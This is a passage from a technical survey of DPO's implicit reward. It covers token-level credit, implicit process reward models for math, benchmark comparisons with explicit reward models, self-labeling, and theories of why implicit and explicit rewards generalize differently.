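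Limited data is another source of uncertainty. Suppose the training set compares only "Jane Austen" with "George Eliot". The best policy has a margin of 2 on this pair, but so does a policy that raises the probability of "Jane" to 0.88 and leaves "Austen" at 0.6. The second policy gives "Austen" a score of zero and still answers "Jane Eyre" 35% of the time. Both policies have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the total scores of answers in the data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the credit given to individual tokens as "weakly identified" for this reason.

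### Do low scores fall on the wrong words?

Rafailov and colleagues looked at token scores in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and colored each token by its score. Both errors stood out, while the scores of the other words hardly changed. Because the second error still stood out, the first had not simply lowered the scores of everything after it.

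Two other examples, a "busted knee" inserted into a runner's story and an "iPhone" inserted into a question about cameras, gave similar results. These results are encouraging, but the paper presents them as qualitative and does not report how often the lowest-scoring token was the error across a large set of summaries. The inserted errors were also blatant, and a false detail that fits its context may be harder to find.

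In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) studied how token scores change during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples and tracked its scores on 200 samples across 15 checkpoints, ranking tokens at each checkpoint by the absolute value of their scores. The rankings became more similar to the final one as training went on, but only 56% of the tokens in the top 20% early in training were still there at the end. About 20% would be expected by chance, so the early scores partly predicted which tokens would rank highest at the end.

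Earlier work had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reflect an early stage of training rather than a permanent flaw in the implicit reward. The growing similarity is weak support for this, because checkpoints close to the end of a run will usually resemble the final one. Scores can also settle on the wrong tokens. The study measured the scores' stability but did not compare them with human judgments of which words improved an answer.

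The same study found that scores are noisier where the reference model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The entropy of its distribution had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of the score across later checkpoints. A large score at such a position may therefore be partly noise, including in examples like the altered salary, since a number in a summary can take many values.

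During training, Se-DPO uses a small network to convert the size of each token's score and the reference model's entropy into a weight, and the loss multiplies the token's score by that weight. The weights average 1 within each answer and change as the policy changes. In a separate run that tracked these weights, the top 20% of tokens early in training overlapped with the final top 20% by only 33.6%.

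On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. When the weights were fixed after a short warm-up, the win rate was only 41.2%, so updating them seems to matter. However, the model's average rating on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The gains show that the weights can be useful in training, but they are only indirect evidence that the method credits the right tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the shaping problem and treat the log ratio as a practical convention, without claiming it is the only valid split.

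### Step scores from final answers

Mathematical reasoning allows a better test, because people can often agree on which step of a solution is wrong. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Process reward models usually need a label for every step. People can write these labels, or a program can estimate them by completing the solution several times from each step and checking how often the final answer is correct. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 completions.

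In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for step labels by training only on whether the final answer is correct. They use the implicit reward to score a complete solution and train the model with one of several losses. One version applies the DPO loss to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Another converts each solution's score into a probability of being correct and trains on single labeled solutions with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. After training, a step's score is the sum of its tokens' log ratios.

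Their justification is an identity about partial answers. The log ratios of the first $t$ tokens add up to a kind of average over all the ways in which the reference model might continue:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

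In the *Emma* example, the two answers that begin with "Jane" have total scores of 0.93 and −1.07, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.51, which matches the score of "Jane". This is between the maximum of 0.93 and the average weighted by the reference probabilities, 0.13. A larger $\beta$ moves the result towards the average, and a smaller one moves it towards the maximum.

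Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes implicit step scores more accurate than labels from sampled completions, which tend to be too low if they use the average outcome and too high if they use the best one. But the implicit score can lie between these two estimates and still be far from the correct value. The identity also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the score of a partial solution agrees with the model's scores for complete solutions, but those scores may be wrong.

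The empirical case for scoring steps with an implicit reward is stronger than the theoretical one. Yuan and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and with a cross-entropy loss, using 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. They then used each version to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three other models, judging each solution by its lowest step score. Averaged over these settings, the DPO version selected a correct solution 50.4% of the time and the cross-entropy version 48.4%. A process reward model trained on the same problems, with step labels estimated by sampling, reached 47.8%, although collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Further training on step labels did not improve the implicit model, but these labels were noisy estimates.

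Other results from the study make the gain look smaller. The untrained Llama model's own log-probabilities, with no reference model, achieved 45.8%. Dropping the reference model after DPO training also made little difference, whereas in RM-Bench it reduced accuracy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model can do without the reference because the starting model had already been through preference training. Although DPO training improved the model's scoring, its accuracy when solving the math problems itself fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

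### Finding the first mistake

A model can choose well between complete solutions by recognizing correct final answers, so this task does not directly test step scores. *ProcessBench* (2024) instead tests whether a model can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero.

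*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) evaluates two implicit models with 7 billion parameters, called EurusPRM. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, while a model of the same size trained on human step labels scored 56.5. Much of the gap came from marking correct solutions as wrong. Across the benchmark's four datasets, the later EurusPRM model approved only 18–44% of correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels approved 86–95%. The models' training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using log ratios. A publicly released model trained on sampled step labels scored 31.5, no better than EurusPRM.

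The two implicit models also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so the models seem to have acted partly as outcome reward models. When choosing the best of eight solutions, they averaged 61.6% and 62.0% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 66.2%, which was also higher than the 64.9% from the model trained on human labels.

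Gao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained several reward models from the same starting models, on solutions labeled only by their final answers. One of them, Q-RM, is an explicit model that learns token scores from pairs of complete solutions, so it had no step labels either. Their own method keeps the log ratio but applies the label at every point in the solution. Training raises the average log ratio of each partial solution that ended correctly and lowers it for those that ended incorrectly. The models achieved these average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

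| Starting model | DPO | Implicit, cross-entropy | Q-RM | Log ratio trained at every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The explicit model clearly beat both standard implicit models in three of the four cases, but the gap was only about 3 points for the largest model. The last column shows that log ratios can locate errors fairly well when training fits partial solutions directly, so the standard implicit models' weakness seems to come mainly from fitting only the total. A change of format may also contribute, because the solutions in ProcessBench lack the tags that marked each kind of step in the training data. When choosing between complete solutions in the familiar format, the standard implicit models were within about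 2 points of Q-RM.

Written reasoning steps can make the score of a whole answer more useful, even if nobody scores the steps separately. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to turn questions into database queries. When the training answers contained only the final queries, DPO made six models worse. When the answers also included written reasoning, DPO improved all ten, and the implicit reward became better at separating correct from incorrect answers. The reasoning may give training more places to assign credit, but the improvement does not show that individual steps received the right scores.

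### Step scores as a training signal

A single reward at the end of a long solution gives reinforcement learning little information about which steps to change. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) addresses this with PRIME, a method that uses implicit token scores. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker labels their final answers. These labels update a separate implicit reward model through cross-entropy. The policy then learns from that model's token scores combined with the final result, measured against the other solutions to the same problem. Because the reward model needs only labels for final answers, it can keep learning as the policy's solutions change.

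PRIME started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and improved average performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model. The resulting model also outperformed Qwen's instruction-tuned math model on seven benchmarks, using a tenth as much training data. But the 15.1% gain includes the benefit of reinforcement learning in general, so it does not measure how much the token scores contributed.

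Gao and colleagues compared PRIME with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with only final results as GRPO's reward. PRIME's average accuracy on math benchmarks was higher for the two Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5%, and 34.4% against 33.5%) but lower for the two Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%). Adding step scores from a DPO model to GRPO helped in two cases and hurt in two. Adding scores from the model trained at every point helped in all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Implicit step scores can therefore improve training, but the standard versions do not do so reliably.

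*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents, where each step is a whole action, such as a move in a multi-turn task. It notes that PRIME works only when outcomes are simply right or wrong, and instead uses a DPO-style loss on pairs of better and worse attempts, with a recent copy of the policy as the reference model. The paper shows that this loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model in which an attempt's reward is the sum of its actions' rewards. The pairs still constrain only that sum, so it is uncertain which actions earned the reward, just as it is with tokens.

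## Testing its accuracy against an explicit reward model

A DPO policy and an explicit reward model can learn from the same preference pairs, and each gives every answer a single score. The derivation of DPO doesn't show which ranks new answers more accurately, but comparing their rankings on held-out labeled pairs can.

### What a fair test needs

The implicit and explicit reward models should start from the same fine-tuned language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so that only the formula for the score differs. Most public leaderboards don't meet these conditions, so a higher score on one may come from better data or a better starting model.

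Each method needs its own search for training settings, because a learning rate that suits one may work badly for the other. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tried twelve combinations of learning rate, β and training length for DPO on Google's open model Gemma-7B. The implicit reward's accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, so a poor choice of settings could lower it by more than 2 percentage points, about the size of the differences these tests are meant to detect.

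The test pairs should come from more than one source. Held-out pairs from the training dataset measure accuracy in distribution, while pairs with different prompts, writers or raters measure accuracy out of distribution, which often matters more in practice. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much of a difference in accuracy is due to chance. The limited size of the test set also adds random error. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points.

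The usual measure is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. The highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues put it at 60–70% for two older sets of human preferences. The margin, or difference between the two scores, shows how strongly a model favors one answer, but raw margins from implicit and explicit reward models are not comparable because β scales only the implicit reward. Dividing each model's margins by their average absolute size puts them on a common scale.

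### The first systematic comparison

Lin and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all of which had already learned to follow instructions. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Each model then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others. These were the two remaining training datasets, a chat dataset called Nectar, a set of long answers to questions from a Reddit forum (WebGPT), and a set of summaries. People had labeled some of the datasets and GPT-4 the others. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds, in percent:

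| Starting model | Training data | Implicit, same source | Explicit, same source | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | Anthropic | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
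| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Anthropic | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On pairs from the training source, the two methods were about equally accurate. The implicit reward averaged 76.7% across the nine rows and the explicit model averaged 76.6%. The explicit model was ahead in 14 of 27 runs (52%). On pairs from the other sources, the implicit reward averaged 63.5% and the explicit model 66.3%, and the explicit model was ahead in every row and in over 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

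Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, the explicit model led by 1.0 point on other sources, while its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The evidence is strong mainly because the explicit model led in every one of these comparisons. Averaging over test sets hides exceptions. In the paper's detailed results for Gemma-2B, the explicit model led in 11 of the 15 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data. After training on Arena, the implicit reward was about 1 point better on UltraFeedback and Nectar. Its largest deficits, of about 5 points, included the one on Nectar after training on Anthropic's dialogues.

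Nectar takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's dialogues and from UltraFeedback, so "out of distribution" does not always mean a new subject. Lin and colleagues changed the answers and the subject separately in two further tests with Gemma-2B. In the first, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but collected new answers from two versions of Llama 3, rated by GPT-4. In the second, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both, so a change in either the answers or the subject was enough to produce a gap.

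The explicit model also gave better results in further training. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma-2B policy that had been through one round of DPO and sampled eight answers to each of a new set of prompts. Either the explicit or the implicit reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the policy was trained on these pairs with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% after two rounds with the explicit model's labels, and to 11.13% with the implicit model's.

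The study tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters, trained mostly on English chat and summaries, with little reasoning or code. Settings were tuned separately for each method, but only on UltraFeedback, and then reused for the other datasets. On RewardBench, the explicit Gemma-2B reward model scored 6 to 7 points higher than the implicit reward after training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogues, but 4 points lower after training on Arena.

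### A matched test with the opposite result

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls weak generalization a critical challenge for the implicit reward, especially when the data shift. But in a matched comparison in *RM-Bench*, the implicit reward did better than the explicit one. Each pair in the benchmark has a correct answer and a wrong one, usually from the same language model and often with only subtle differences. Every answer comes in short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions, so the correct answer is not always the more polished one.

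The comparison used 13-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 2.5 series. For each of four training datasets, the benchmark scored a DPO policy, with and without its reference model, and an explicit reward model. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit model | DPO policy without its reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
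| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The explicit model led by about as much in the earlier study, which used two of the same training datasets. *RM-Bench* suggests that the reference model explains the advantage, because the DPO policies scored below the explicit models without it. But that drop doesn't explain why the complete log ratio beat an explicit model. The paper gives only one accuracy for each model, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

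The two studies differ in model size, training recipe and type of test, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. Together, their results make it unlikely that either kind of model generalizes better in every case. Razin and colleagues later examined whether the way each model computes its score affects how it generalizes.

Both kinds of model usually gave a higher reward to the answer with the more elaborate style, even when it was wrong. The implicit reward of Tülu 2 DPO 13B ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly when the correct answer was more elaborate, but only 37.7% when the wrong answer was. The figures for RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, were 88.6% and 34.9%.

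### Scores on public benchmarks

RewardBench covers many more DPO models, although without matched training. It has sections on ordinary chat, trick questions and close calls ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning, which includes code. A fifth section, "Prior Sets", contains test data from older preference datasets. Here are some of the accuracies that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, in percent:

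| Model | Score type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | Explicit | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | Implicit | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

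The implicit rewards were about as accurate as explicit reward models on ordinary chat and did reasonably well on trick questions, but they were close to chance on the older datasets. Part of that gap exists because some explicit models had trained on the training portions of the same datasets. However, the Starling reward models had not, and the 34-billion-parameter one still scored 71.4%. Lambert and colleagues did not explain the gap.

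Larger DPO models did not always score higher. The overall score of the Tülu 2 models rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but three Qwen chat models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters all scored between 68 and 70. The best reward model in the study, an explicit one with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0.

Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO models by the policy's probability alone. Average accuracy over the four main sections fell for every model, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. Accuracy on safety fell most, by 10 to 49 points. Accuracy on reasoning changed little for most models and improved for several, possibly because many reasoning pairs contrast working code with nearly identical code that contains a bug, and an ordinary language model may already assign the bug a low probability.

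Unusually, the Qwen models' accuracy on ordinary chat rose by 25 to 36 points without the reference model. Their documentation does not specify which reference model DPO used, so the benchmark may have paired them with the wrong one. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy dropped to around the level of random guessing.

Newer benchmarks include few implicit reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly on previously unpublished prompts. The leading models in its results are explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of DPO policies as reward models, because developers may simply have stopped submitting them.

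*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark that includes implicit reward models, tests whether a reward model adapts to what a particular user wants. For each of its 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, a request for a definition of armed robbery might come from someone drafting a legal document or from someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. Because the best answer to one prompt is a poor answer to another, judging general quality is of little help.

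Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO policy, both from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 family. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 55.4%. In picking the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was correct 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward 31.1%. The two models share a backbone, but their training data and settings may differ, so this comparison is less controlled than the two matched ones.

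The two implicit rewards in the study were about as consistent as most of the explicit models, so unstable scores do not seem to be the main problem. Each prompt in the benchmark has two paraphrases. The implicit rewards gave all four answers the same ranking, right or wrong, across the three wordings 56% and 59% of the time, compared with 49% to 60% for most explicit models.

All these comparisons involve models that are small by current standards. The largest matched comparison used models with 13 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model had no explicit reward model trained on the same data to compare it with. It is uncertain whether either gap persists in much larger models.

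### Labeling a policy's own answers

Every DPO run produces an implicit reward without extra training, so it can be used to label new data even if a separate reward model would be somewhat more accurate. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with a self-labeling method called DICE. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-Beta and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of about 10,000 prompts from the original preference data. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit rewards became a new preference pair for further DPO. For the Zephyr policy, the length penalty was 2.3 units of reward per 100 characters. The best mixture tested was half new pairs and half original ones.

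After two rounds, the policies had these length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Further training | Zephyr | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| DPO with the policy prompted to grade its own answers | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DPO with labels from the implicit reward | 20.7 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues chose β by performance on AlpacaEval 2, which may slightly inflate the scores of all the trained policies there. But the gains were similar on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions with a different automatic judge, where Zephyr's score rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama 3's from 22.3% to 39.1%.

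Most of the improvement came from the length correction. In the first round with Zephyr, training the policy only on data labeled with the uncorrected score raised the win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the length penalty raised it to 18.9%, and also mixing in the original pairs raised it to 19.0%. But doubling the penalty shortened the average answer from 1,848 to 1,185 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.9%.

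Chen and colleagues also trained an explicit reward model with the same starting model and preference data as Zephyr. They then used GPT-4o to label 500 pairs of the policy's answers. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's labels on 69.8% of pairs and the explicit model on 62.4%. Another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs instead of about 60,000, reached 65.6%.

The choice of pairs probably contributed to the implicit reward's apparent clear win. The 500 pairs came from the dataset built in the first round, so each contained the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked highest and lowest out of 16. A reward model is usually more accurate on pairs where its margin is large, and these pairs were not selected for large margins under the explicit models. Pairs drawn at random from the 16 answers would have given a fairer comparison.

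Differences in setup also explain some of the apparent conflict between this result and the Gemma-2B experiment. Lin and colleagues labeled answers to new prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues reused prompts from the original training data and corrected for length. The implicit reward may be good enough to rank a policy's own answers to familiar prompts but less accurate than an explicit model in other settings.

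Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds of self-labeling, and they warn that training can collapse if the first DPO run produced a poor implicit reward. Self-labeling adds no outside judgment about the new answers, so an error in the implicit reward can carry over into the next policy, which then scores the next round of answers. Mixing in the original preference pairs dilutes these errors but doesn't remove them.

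### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts a near tie and a confident mistake as the same error. Suppose two reward models each misrank 30 of 100 pairs, one by a margin of 0.1 and the other by a margin of 3. On those pairs, the first model gives the rejected response a 52% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 95%. Both models are 70% accurate, but the second would push a policy much harder toward the rejected responses.

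Pairs with one right answer also reveal little about how a model scores equally good answers. RewardBench 2 includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The benchmark gives a model more credit for placing every correct color above every wrong answer, with a gap larger than the differences among the correct colors. A model could get this ranking right and still strongly favor "red" over "green", and a policy trained with that model would learn to give less varied answers.

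How much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on its use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from several standard tests. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In PPO runs with 17 explicit reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had started from a different model than the policy.

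An implicit reward always shares its starting model with the policy that defines it, which could be an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with explicit reward models, so their experiment doesn't test this. Reward accuracy also doesn't measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

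## Why it generalizes differently from an explicit reward model

In a matched comparison, an implicit and an explicit reward model differ only in the formula for the score. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why this difference changes how the models rank unfamiliar answers. One is that writing good answers is harder than judging them, and the implicit reward comes from a model that writes answers. The other is that the implicit reward depends too heavily on the exact words in its training data.

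### Is judging easier than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain why DPO often produces worse policies than two-stage training by pointing out that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. They prove that the two methods should arrive at the same policies if training finds the exact optimum and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards. The two-stage method has no extra information, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgments.

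A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* still reports a gap between ordinary DPO and a two-stage version. Both methods trained models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and both used the DPO loss, so they differed only in their data. Ordinary DPO learned directly from human comparisons. In the two-stage version, an explicit reward model trained on those comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO then learned from the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO and 56.1% after the two-stage version. For the larger model, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

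Swamy and colleagues suggest that, for many tasks, a good reward function is simpler than the policy that maximizes it, and that neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions. Two-stage training first learns a simple reward function, so it only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO has to search among all policies.

This account predicts that the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and the later version tests this in two ways. One test used two-word summaries, which are much easier to write, and the second stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test took its labels from ROUGE-L, a metric that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model never sees. Judging by this metric requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The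 second stage brought no gain in this test, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.352 against 0.354 for ordinary DPO.

Both results fit the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result also fits the rival explanation. ROUGE-L scores exact word matches, so relying too much on exact words would barely lower a model's score. Both tests measure the quality of the policy's summaries, not how accurately its implicit reward ranks answers.

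*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares three ways of scoring answers by the likelihood each gives to held-out preference labels. Among the smaller models, an explicit reward model got 0.593, a policy trained and scored without a reference model got 0.567, and DPO got 0.526. The larger models came in the same order. Likelihood depends on the size of the margins as well as their sign, so a DPO model with small margins can get a low value even if it ranks answers well. However, the explicit model also did best at choosing among 25 summaries, where only the ranking matters. Swamy and colleagues first call the root cause of this gap "still unclear", but later suggest that the explicit model only has to learn a simple reward function, while the implicit one has to learn something as complex as a generator of good answers.

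*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a workshop paper, makes a similar case. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. It adds that learning through token probabilities is inefficient because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare. A policy with limited capacity may also be unable to express the reward behind the data at all, the problem Gopalan describes in the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*.

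### Recognizing answers the policy cannot write

Razin and colleagues dispute the step from "the implicit reward belongs to a generator" to "it has to learn to generate". They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly while its policy almost never writes a correct one. The proof takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor:

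$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so reward accuracy is 100%. But the total probability of correct answers has grown by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy solves it fewer than three times in a billion.

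A policy's implicit reward can separate correct answers from wrong ones even if the policy is no better than the reference model at finding correct answers. For example, a policy could copy the reference model's token probabilities until the answer is complete, then check the answer and lower the probability of the end token only if the answer is wrong. A wrong answer would then get a negative implicit reward, and a correct one would get zero.

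The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Razin and colleagues therefore trained implicit and explicit reward models on a task whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt described a network of ten points, some joined by lines. The chosen answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. The rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form such a route. Ten points allow 181,440 round trips, but checking one takes only ten look-ups.

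After training on 1,000 examples, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly. But when the same model wrote one answer for each of the 1,000 training prompts and 200 test prompts, none of the answers was a Hamiltonian cycle. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to learn to generate correct responses for its implicit reward to score responses accurately. It is weaker evidence about how much data each kind of model needs, because both kinds learned this task well from 1,000 examples. A difference could still appear with fewer examples or on a messier task. Razin and colleagues also accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO's policies do worse than those from two-stage training. They object to it as an explanation for the difference in the two rewards' accuracy, which they explain differently.

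### What one training step does to other answers

The analysis examines how a single training step changes the reward of some other answer. At each point in a text, a language model computes a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The representation of a prompt $x$ and complete answer $y$ is $h_{x,y}$. To compute the reward, an explicit reward model multiplies each number in $h_{x,y}$ by a learned weight and adds up the products. A language model instead has one list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and uses them to turn the representation of the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

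The analysis assumes that training changes only these weights and leaves the representations fixed. After one step on a preference pair $(x, y_c, y_r)$, the explicit reward of another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r_\phi(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, the weight on the pair, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The reward rises if the new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. The words themselves have no influence except through the representations, so an answer can gain reward without sharing a single token with the chosen one.

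For the implicit reward, the change involves every token of the new answer and every token of the training answers:

$$\Delta \hat r_\theta(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_c)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{c,<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_r)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{r,<l}} \big\rangle \Big].$$

The inner products now compare the contexts in which two tokens appear, and the coefficient $\rho_{k,l}$ determines the direction of the effect. For token $k$ of the new answer and token $l$ of a training answer $v$, it is

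$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v_{<l}) \big\rangle.$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and the last measures how similar the predictions are in the two contexts.

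When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, so similarity to the chosen answer raises the reward, as it does in an explicit model. The coefficient can be negative when the tokens differ, in which case similarity lowers the reward. This is most likely when either token could plausibly replace the other, as with synonyms.

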